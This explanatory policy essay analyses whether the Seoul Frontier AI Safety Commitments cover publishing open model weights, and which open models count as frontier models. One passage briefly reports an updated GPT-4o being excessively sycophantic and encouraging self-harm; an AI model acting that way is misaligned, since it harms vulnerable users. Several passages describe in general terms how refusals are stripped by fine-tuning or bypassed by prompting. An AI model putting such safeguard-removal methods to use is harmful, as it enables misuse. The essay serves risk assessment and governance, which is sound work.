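# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Release of Open-Weight Models

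## What did the companies promise at Seoul, and what is an open-weight release?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by twenty AI developers. Each promised to set the level at which severe risks from its most advanced models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below that level. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

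Several of the companies that signed also release open-weight models. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A company cannot take back such a release, so a mistake about its risks is much harder to correct than one about the risks of an online chatbot.

### Who signed

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two are South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

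On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris, the British government added four more companies to the pledge. According to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, they were NVIDIA, the chip designer; Magic, a Californian company that wants to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding; and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The government last updated the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that same day.

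Some signatories were advertising their open models as they signed. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, pointed to Llama 3 as the company's newest "open source model". Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, described her institute in the same release as "committed to open source its large language models". 01.AI specialised in open models when it joined. These signatories evidently did not understand the pledge to rule out open releases as such. Neither Clegg nor Aaraj explained what would happen if a model they meant to publish turned out to be dangerous.

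The signatories call the commitments voluntary. In the press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The governments at Seoul also issued their own documents. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, whose text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 nations and the EU (China was not among them) set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Under the companies' pledge, each company sets its own thresholds without waiting for shared ones.

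### What the text contains

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a plain-text copy of the companies' short pledge, taken from an archive of AI policy documents. In its opening lines, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The pledge applies only to "frontier" models, meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models.

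The companies also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), guarding proprietary and unreleased weights against theft, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three "outcomes".

Outcome 1 concerns managing risk. The companies will:

- **I.** assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment, and take into account foreseeable misuse and how well the mitigations work;
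- **II.** set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model comes;
- **III.** describe the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds;
- **IV.** set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, go further only if the residual risk would stay below it, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all;
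- **V.** keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 concerns accountability:

- **VI.** adhere to paragraphs I to V, and assign the roles and resources that this takes.

Outcome 3 concerns transparency:

- **VII.** tell the public how they are implementing the pledge, except where that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and share more with trusted actors such as their home governments;
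- **VIII.** explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework, if they do at all.

Paragraph IV contains the promise to stop. Most of the other paragraphs deal with how a company can tell when to stop, and with letting others see how it decides. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies publish the changes and their reasons.

### How a threshold leads to a decision

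Paragraph IV relies on three terms, which a company encounters in this order: threshold, mitigation and residual risk.

A threshold is the level at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, becomes intolerable. A company may define it by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting where people will use the model, but it must be possible to check whether a model has crossed it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes an example from OpenAI, which rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021.

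If a company's tests show that a new model gives that kind of help, the company may still be able to release it. The company first applies mitigations. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its answers, and perhaps admits only customers whose identity it has checked. Then it tests again, ideally with people who try hard to get round the safeguards. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and the company has to compare this with its threshold, rather than the risk of the model without mitigations. If the residual risk is low enough, the release can go ahead. Otherwise, the company adds mitigations, and if none is good enough, it holds the model back.

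*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments". In its example, *if* a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, *then* the developer strengthens its security, controls deployment and monitors use in real time. But a developer can only monitor use in real time if it has some control over the machines that run the model. So the same model can be below a threshold as an online service and above it as a download, because the download comes without some of the mitigations.

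*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer should treat an open-weight model as crossing a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The Seoul text contains no such rule. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the current name of the signatory Zhipu.

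### What changes when a company publishes the weights

A trained model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and for leading models that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues report. Whoever has the file has the result of that spending. (They still need something to run it on. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise.)

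In a closed release, the company keeps the file. People type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the company decides what comes back. In an open-weight release, the company offers the file itself for download. These are two points on a longer scale. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose developers publish weights, data and code without restriction. Much of what people call "open source" AI falls short of that last level. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come without training code. For misuse, the licence probably matters less than the download, since anyone who has the file can ignore the licence.

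Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights. People download that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI does not control their copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

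**Monitoring.** The company behind a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and enforce its rules of use. Once people run the weights on their own machines, no one can do any of this centrally. Casper and colleagues add that researchers also struggle to learn how far open models spread and what people do with them. This hides both misuse and a good deal of ordinary, beneficial use, which matters to both sides of the argument about openness.

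**Safeguards.** Users can easily disable filters that sit outside the model by running the model without them. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but often not much harder. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can undo them with a small number of harmful examples, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken them. Not everyone who wants to misuse a model needs the skill to do this, because one capable person can remove the refusals and publish the result for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

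Open and closed models differ less clearly here than they do on recall. Users also get past closed models' safeguards through prompting, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an API, which can override the safeguards too. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one mitigation that still works fairly well after a model's weights are released. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. It doesn't help much if a user gives the model the missing information.

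### What openness is good for

Access to a model's weights lets outsiders remove its safeguards, but it also lets them test whether those safeguards work. Outside researchers can audit an open-weight model for flaws and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights, because an API returns answers and not the calculations behind them. Casper and colleagues give the example of R1, a model close to the frontier that the Chinese company DeepSeek released, allowing independent safety research on it. Having more people examine a model makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a serious flaw.

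Open weights also let scientists repeat each other's experiments on the same model, though repeating the training would also take the data and code, which most developers keep private. Groups that could never pay for a training run can build on an existing model. This is partly an argument about competition, because published weights lower the cost of entry. If a handful of rich firms hold all the capable models, everyone else builds on their terms. Bengio and colleagues particularly stress that communities in poorer regions and speakers of minority languages can adapt an open model for themselves, since a commercial developer may have little reason to serve them.

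Open-weight models also give users local control. A hospital that does not want to send patient records to another company's servers can run a model on its own servers, and someone without a reliable internet connection can run one on their own computer. Tse and colleagues argue that cybersecurity defenders benefit similarly, because they can adapt a model and run it on their own systems, which speeds up their response and makes them less dependent on a few closed providers.

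So keeping weights closed also has risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that publishing some models' weights might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while withholding others might seriously hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Which danger is larger depends mostly on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Developers can release stronger models in stages, first to vetted researchers and later, if ever, to the public. This keeps much of the outside scrutiny but gives up much of the local control while the weights stay private.

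In principle, a pledge built around thresholds suits this situation because it restrains a company only when a model is dangerous. Whether the Seoul commitments work that way for open-weight models depends on whether the text, which refers to developing and "deploying" models, covers publishing weights, what the companies wrote about weights in the frameworks they had promised, and what they did when they had a model ready to publish.

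## Does a promise not to "deploy" cover publishing weights?

The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", and they do not use the terms "open source" or "open weights". A company that publishes weights could therefore claim that it only put a file on the internet and that the people who ran the model deployed it.

On the most natural reading, publishing weights is one way to deploy a model, so a signatory may do it only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds it has set for itself. A signatory that exceeded those thresholds would have a poor defence if it argued that publishing weights is not deployment.

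### The case for coverage

The argument has three premises:

1. Before a signatory deploys a frontier model, it will assess the risks, taking into account the context of deployment, foreseeable misuse and how well its mitigations work (paragraph I).
2. It will deploy the model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds (paragraph IV).
3. Publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it.

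If all three premises are true, a signatory will publish a frontier model's weights only if it judges that the residual risk of doing so would stay below its thresholds. The pledge doesn't cover weaker models, however a company releases them. The first two premises closely paraphrase the pledge as AGORA reproduces it, so a sceptic has to dispute the third.

If the third premise holds, the word "context" in paragraph I means that a company cannot test a model behind its own interface, with all the filters running, and rely on the result when it publishes the weights. It can hardly call the removal of safeguards unforeseeable, since people have already removed them from thousands of open models. The ministerial statement that governments signed at Seoul lists "deployment contexts" and "reach" among the things to consider when assessing a frontier model's risks, and a model that anybody can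 copy has a wider reach than most.

Publishing weights fits the ordinary meaning of "deploy", which is to put something into use, because companies publish weights so that people will use them. The structure of the pledge also supports this reading. It pairs "develop" with "deploy" throughout and calls for companies to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle". If publishing weights were neither developing nor deploying, a signatory would have to check the residual risk before launching a chatbot, which it could shut down the next day, but not before publishing weights, which it could never take back.

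Paragraph III makes the gap look even stranger, because it lists "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" among the mitigations that should keep risks within the thresholds. One reason to guard weights is that a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for anything. That danger remains if the company later publishes the weights, even though they no longer count as "unreleased".

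### How officials used the word

Before the summit, the UK government had already described open releases as deployments. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, offered AI companies a menu of practices for their safety policies. The paper lists several stages of deployment: internal use, public release through an API, and finally "Irreversible deployment, for example, open-sourcing of models". It also lists questions a developer faces about how to deploy a model, including "whether it should be deployed through an API or open-sourced".

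Many of the pledge's procedures also appear in that paper. Companies would set thresholds in advance, tie mitigations to each one, reassess the residual risk afterwards, and prepare to pause if the mitigations were not in place. The pledge's vocabulary therefore probably came from the paper along with its ideas. This is an inference, however. The government presented the paper as a set of options rather than as policy, and the companies that signed the pledge at Seoul did not sign the paper.

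A second British document, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), appeared three months before the summit. It described an emerging consensus on the need to explore "pre-deployment" testing for the most powerful systems, "including where systems might be released openly". Testing before an open release is "pre-deployment" only if the release counts as a deployment.

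Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, summed up the companies' task as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the summit. "Release" is the usual word for publishing weights, and it also covers launching a chatbot. Yoshua Bengio similarly said he was glad that the companies had promised to hold back any extremely risky model until they had made it safe. A company can do that with an open-weight model only before it publishes the weights.

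Donelan's remark shows that a minister closely involved in the pledge understood it as a limit on releasing models, with no exception for models whose weights a company meant to publish. But she was speaking for only one of the two host governments, in a sentence written for the press, and she may not have had downloads in mind. The companies also agreed to the text, not to her summary of it.

Publishing weights is also a form of deployment in a later framework by Tse and colleagues, which the signatory Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) helped to write. Its deployment options range from a fully closed API to fully open weights. If a model crosses one of the framework's red lines, the developer suspends the release. This is good evidence of how Z.AI understands deployment, but the framework came out two years after Seoul, and nineteen other companies signed the pledge.

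### The narrower reading

Some sources use "deploy" in a way that may not cover publishing weights. The glossary in the UK government's February 2024 document defines "AI deployers" as those who supply or use an AI application to provide a product or service to an end user. This fits well with a hospital that downloads a model and builds a tool for its doctors, but it is an awkward fit for a company that uploads weights and runs no service. Tse and colleagues also write of people who download weights, fine-tune them and deploy them, so even in their framework the word sometimes refers to what users do.

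But more than one party can deploy the same model. The developer deploys it by releasing it to the public, and the hospital deploys it by putting it into use. The hospital's own duties do not relieve the developer of the promise it made about its release. The developer also decides whether the weights become public, and it is the only party that can test the model before then.

A more political argument for the narrow reading is that the pledge doesn't mention open release, which was so contentious in 2024 that the drafters can't have overlooked it. Before the summit, ICFG's *AI Summit South Korea briefing* asked governments to take a joint position on open-sourcing advanced AI. On the other side, *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, complained that some large companies were lobbying for safety measures that would hamper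 open-source developers. In February the British government was still asking whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release. Perhaps the drafters left the subject out because they could not agree on it. If so, it would be a mistake to read a rule about it into their general words.

This might explain why the pledge contains no *special* rule for open weights, such as a ban above some level of capability or a duty to release in stages. It is a weaker argument for exempting them. The drafters wrote exceptions where they wanted them, as they did for sensitive information in paragraph VII, but paragraph IV contains none for open releases. A general promise about deploying models ordinarily applies to every way of deploying them, so if the signatories wanted an exception, they needed to write it in.

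### What "unreleased" weights imply

The best textual evidence that the pledge allows companies to publish weights is the word "unreleased", which appears twice. The companies promise in the opening part to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and paragraph III uses a similar phrase about security controls. The word implies that some weights would be released, so the signatories expected open-weight releases to continue. Remarks by Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute at the time also suggest this.

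The phrase is older than the Seoul pledge. It comes from voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and appears again in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023). In the next sentence of both documents, the companies agree that it is vital that weights be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered".

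The Seoul text has the phrase about protecting weights but not the sentence about releasing them, probably because the drafters no longer needed that sentence. "Considering" security risks is a loose requirement, whereas paragraphs I and IV more strictly require an assessment, a threshold and a decision that depends on both. Someone who favours the narrow reading could instead infer that the drafters chose not to cover releases, and without a record of the drafting, nobody outside can be sure.

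The word "unreleased" implies that a company may release some weights, but not which ones. Similarly, a rule that shops must lock up their unsold fireworks assumes that shops sell fireworks, but leaves open whether they may sell them to children. In the Seoul pledge, the rule about which models to release is in paragraph IV.

### Companies choose their own thresholds

Setting high thresholds is a more promising route for a company that wants to publish weights. Under paragraph II, the company has to explain its choice and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should also take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them can veto the thresholds.

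A company could set thresholds that no model will reach for years. Its pledge would then require little for either chatbots or downloadable models, so this is not an exemption for open weights.

Could a company set a separate, higher threshold for open releases? The notes at the end of the pledge allow companies to define thresholds partly by "deployment contexts", so the idea isn't absurd. But a threshold marks the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and someone who is harmed by a weapon is no better off because its maker used a downloaded model. The company would need to argue that openness brings benefits worth a greater risk. The UK government's paper of 2023 gives this argument some support, since it acknowledges that the benefits of open models for researchers may in some cases outweigh the added risks. The company can make that case when it sets its thresholds and explains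 them in public. Once a model's residual risk exceeds a threshold, paragraph IV offers no way to set the benefits against it. (Whether a company may discount risks that other available models already pose is a separate question.)

### One model, two releases

Paragraph IV can permit one way of releasing a model and rule out another. For example, suppose a company can express risk as a single number. Its threshold is 2, and its new model has a risk of 10 before any mitigations.

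The company first considers offering the model through an interface that it controls. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the answers and bans customers who keep making such requests. Together these safeguards cut the risk by 90%, from 10 to 1, even after allowing for users who get past them. The risk is now below the limit of 2, so the release can go ahead.

Now suppose that the company publishes the weights instead. Most people who download the model leave it as it is, but those who want to do harm have a reason to remove the safeguards or find a version from which someone else has removed them. Suppose that the people who do this account for 60% of the original risk, though they may be a tiny fraction of all users. Their part of the risk stays at 6. Assume for simplicity that the safeguards work equally well for everyone who leaves them in place, even on a home computer.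 The safeguards then cut the other 4 by 90%, to 0.4.

| Release | Risk where safeguards stay | Risk where users remove them | Residual risk | Below 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Published weights | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | No |

Suppose the initial risk is *R*, the safeguards remove a share *e* of it when left in place, and users who account for a share *s* of the risk disable them. The residual risk is then *R* × (1 − *e* × (1 − *s*)). The company can use this formula to work out what would have to change before it could publish the weights.

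Better refusals and filters won't reduce the risk enough. Even if they worked perfectly for everyone who left them on, the residual risk would be 6, because they do nothing about people who remove them. Making them harder to remove would be enough only if the people who still succeeded accounted for no more than about 11% of the risk. The company could also reduce the initial risk in a way that survives the release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If the other numbers stayed the same, the initial risk would have to fall from 10 to about 3.1.

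Real companies do not have such numbers. They mostly define thresholds by what a model can do, and they judge the residual risk from tests and expert opinion. The example also assumes that both releases begin with the same risk of 10, which is doubtful. Publishing the weights may attract malicious users who would have avoided a monitored service, but it may also help defenders, which lowers the risk for everyone. Tse and colleagues' method includes this second effect, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm at the time of release. A company could therefore dispute the 6.4, but if publishing is deploying, it can't use the 1 from the interface to justify publishing the weights.

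A company does not have to shelve a model just because it fails the test for published weights. The promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model "at all" is a last resort that applies only "in the extreme". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an academic paper, calls this clause "a strong pre-commitment". The clause does not apply to the company in the example, because keeping the weights private is an effective mitigation.

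### After the weights are out

Paragraph V is harder to apply to published weights. In it, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to manage risk, including processes to monitor whether their mitigations are adequate and to "identify additional mitigations as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". A company with a closed model can do all of this after launch. If it finds a new kind of abuse, it can add a filter for every user the same day.

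A company that has published weights can still do some monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest that it can look at how people abuse comparable closed models and infer that some users of the open model are doing the same. It can also examine modified versions on public hosting sites, and developers can warn each other about incidents. They accept that these methods do not fully replace the monitoring possible with a closed model. The methods might well catch a popular version with the refusals removed, but they would probably miss a small group working with a private copy, which may be the case that matters most for something like a biological weapon.

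Additional mitigations are a bigger problem. Read literally, paragraph V only requires a company to "identify" them, which it can do at any time. But their purpose is to keep risks below the thresholds, and releasing a safer version won't do that, because the people the developer worries about can keep using the old one. The developer therefore has to work outside the model, for instance by asking hosting platforms to check who downloads it or by helping defenders prepare.

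The risk can rise without the developer doing anything. Suppose that when the company in the example publishes the weights, people who have removed the safeguards account for only 5% of the risk. The residual risk is then 1.45, and the release seems to pass. Six months later someone posts a version without safeguards, which raises the share to 60% and the residual risk to 6.4. New fine-tuning methods or better tools for connecting models to other software could have a similar effect.

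So a developer has to assess this later risk before release. Paragraph IV already suggests this, since a company may proceed only if it judges that residual risks "would stay below the thresholds", which requires a forecast. For a closed model, the forecast can cover a fairly short period because the company can correct its mistakes. For published weights, it has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use the model, because the company cannot revisit the decision.

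Such an assessment has to include attacks on the model itself. Tse and colleagues recommend that before a release developers fine-tune their own model for harmful purposes and edit its weights, to learn what a well-resourced group could get from it. Ordinary tests, in which someone types in prompts and reads the answers, give only a lower limit on how bad the worst case could be. They also recommend testing again whenever the release mode changes, which would include a move from an API to a download. The UK government had similarly suggested in 2023 that companies let outside evaluators fine-tune their models and, where possible, use versions without safety mitigations.

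These tests leave considerable uncertainty. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Some tests of safeguards also make them look more durable than they are, and developers cannot test a model against techniques that have not been invented yet. A careful developer would therefore want a wide margin between its estimate and its threshold, but the pledge contains no rule about how wide.

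Releasing a model in stages can reduce the uncertainty. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to the framework it helped to write. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through an API, the developer can see how people try to misuse it and can still withdraw it. But the developer learns less about what people will do when they can retrain the model themselves.

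If the forecast is wrong, the company has not necessarily broken its promise. Under paragraph IV it promised to act on its assessment of the risk, and a careful assessment can be mistaken. A company that published a frontier model's weights without ever testing the model with its safeguards removed would find it much harder to argue that it had kept that promise, because its assessment would have left out the misuse that was easiest to foresee.

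## Which open-weight models count as frontier models?

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They do not require a company to assess a weaker model before publishing its weights, or to withhold those weights.

The pledge makes more sense if its definition is read loosely, so that a model counts as a frontier model if it comes close to the most capable ones. This reading would include the strongest open-weight models, but probably not smaller ones such as Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. A literal reading would exclude nearly every open-weight model, because even the best trail the best closed models by several months. Many of the excluded models are far more capable than the models that led the field when the companies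 signed.

### Most advanced at what time?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that allows rough comparisons between models from different years. It combines the results of many tests into one score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete in METR's tests.

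When the companies signed, the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was eight days old. It scores 128.8 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. So it matters a great deal whether "the most advanced models" means those of May 2024 or today's.

If new models are compared with the best models of May 2024, the threshold will stay fixed at GPT-4o's level, and the pledge will soon cover almost every new general-purpose model. That fits poorly with the word "frontier", which suggests a threshold that rises as models improve. The more natural comparison is with the best models at the time of release.

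Defining frontier AI relative to the best current models creates some problems. Under Paragraph I of the pledge, companies should assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", but at that stage they can't be sure whether the new model will count as frontier AI, because nobody knows how good rival models will be when it is ready. A company may also offer a model through its own service and publish the weights a year later, when better models exist. If the model no longer counts as frontier AI, the company could publish the weights without the kind of risk assessment it had pledged to do before launching the service, even though published weights are harder to control than a service.

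After release, a leading model usually loses its lead within months, but people go on downloading and altering it for much longer. If the Seoul commitments stopped applying to a model once a better one appeared, the company's promise to keep checking its mitigations would lapse just as new ways of removing them were spreading. It would be more sensible to keep counting such a model as a frontier model, but the text does not settle this.

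### How close does a model have to be?

If "match or exceed" means that a model has to at least equal the single best one, then neither xAI's Grok 4.6, at 156.2, nor Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, at 155.2, was a frontier model on 1 September 2026, even though each is its company's highest-scoring model in the data. The pledge would have covered little beyond the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

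The signatories can't have meant "match" this strictly. In the text as AGORA reproduces it, they undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, which suggests that each had such models or expected to have them. Some signatories' models were far behind GPT-4o at the time. The Technology Innovation Institute had released Falcon 2 11B twelve days before the summit, and it scores 109.1, almost 20 points below GPT-4o. The institute may have been making a promise about models it hoped to build. But if the pledge was to mean anything for most of its signatories, "match" must allow some distance from the leader.

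The plural "models" also supports the looser reading, because it suggests a comparison with a leading group. The pledge doesn't define the size of that group, so each company can choose its own cutoff. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's September data and ranks ninth overall. It counts as a frontier model if the group is the top ten, but not if it is the top five.

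### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better.

The word "clearly" matters here because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient standard for open models. If their best-estimate score had to be higher than that of the model they were catching up with, the lag would be six months.

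The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so these lags translate into points as follows:

- four months: 14 × 4/12 ≈ 5 points;
- six months: 14 × 6/12 = 7 points.

Epoch AI measured the difference in scores directly and found an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Five points is therefore probably too low for that period. The gap had not been closing, as Epoch AI had put it at three months and about 7 points in October 2025.

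The gap also moves up and down as companies release new models. Moonshot, which did not sign the pledge, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 157.3, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. The best open model from a signatory in the September data is Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out in June and scores 152.0. On a literal reading, it falls outside the pledge by 10 points, but it scores 23 points above GPT-4o, a bigger difference than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

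Z.AI doesn't seem to think that its open models are too weak to count. The title of the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, suggests that some open-weight models are frontier models.

These figures may understate the gap. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-model developers work harder to improve results on the public tests. Companies that develop closed models also do not always release their best ones, and the index leaves out models without enough public results.

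Unreleased models also complicate the definition, because the signatories did not limit "the most advanced models" to those the public can use. If secret models count, a company could claim that its open model is out of scope by pointing to a better one that a rival is thought to have, and nobody outside the rival could check. It seems fairer to compare a model with those whose abilities are publicly known. A company also should not be able to exempt a model it is about to publish because it has a stronger unreleased one.

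### In every ability, or in one?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single number hides which abilities account for it. A model could be mediocre overall but excellent at finding security flaws in software. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

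The pledge excludes purely specialised tools, because it covers only "general-purpose" models that can do a wide variety of tasks. It is less clear about a general-purpose model that leads in only one field. The phrase "the capabilities present in the most advanced models" most naturally refers to overall ability. But the pledge is meant to prevent severe risks, which usually come from particular abilities. For example, a model that is weak at mathematics could still help someone make a biological weapon.

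Cyberattacks are the best-studied case, and for them the choice between the two readings currently makes little difference. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2 and found that it did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that the best open model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

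Open models have continued to lag since then. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's research, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. If the definition were applied to each ability separately, GLM-5.3's cyber skills would not bring it into scope, unless being half a year behind is close enough to "match". That reading could matter for a model that someone trains especially heavily in biology or chemistry.

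### How companies define the scope of their frameworks

Meta's February safety framework (Meta, 2025) adopts the Seoul definition almost word for word. Citing the pledge, Meta writes that the framework relates to its "forthcoming most advanced models and systems" that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The word "forthcoming" removes one ambiguity by excluding models that Meta had already published, but the rest of the sentence keeps the others.

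Meta's procedure shows more clearly how a company might apply the definition. While planning a model, its staff compare the expected abilities, uses and computing needs with those of Meta's own models and of models available elsewhere. They then pick a "reference class" of comparable models to help them choose tests and mitigations. If they expect the new model to "significantly exceed current frontier capabilities", they study in advance whether it might create novel risks. A model expected only to match the frontier would not trigger this study.

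Meta also writes in the framework that it intends to continue releasing models openly, in line with the processes described there. It evidently expected some of these to be frontier models. On a strict reading, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta published two months later, did not meet that expectation, because it scored about 12 points below the leader at the time.

Other companies start from similar language. In passages that METR quotes, Amazon promises safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses one of its thresholds, and Google DeepMind's thresholds concern "frontier AI models or systems". Magic promises detailed tests before it deploys "frontier coding models", so it defines the frontier by a single ability, at least for its own purposes. OpenAI uses the term "covered systems" instead.

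Governments also have to decide which models to cover, and they can use criteria other than capability. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework does not cover open models so far. The Seoul text does not exempt open models.

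### A moving frontier and fixed dangers

Whether a model belongs to the frontier depends on how good other models are, but its ability to help someone make a weapon does not. Most companies set thresholds that reflect this. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR compared, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft rates a model "critical" if, among other things, it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person developing a known threat of this kind. Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI.

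These thresholds are absolute, so they don't change when a rival releases a better model. The ministers at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds of the same sort, which the UK government described as marking when a model's capabilities "could pose 'severe risks' without appropriate mitigations".

The pledge uses both kinds of test in sequence. A company first asks whether its model is a frontier model, and has to ask whether the model crosses a threshold only if it is. If the frontier moves, a model can therefore be dangerous enough to cross a threshold but not have to be tested against it, because other models are more capable.

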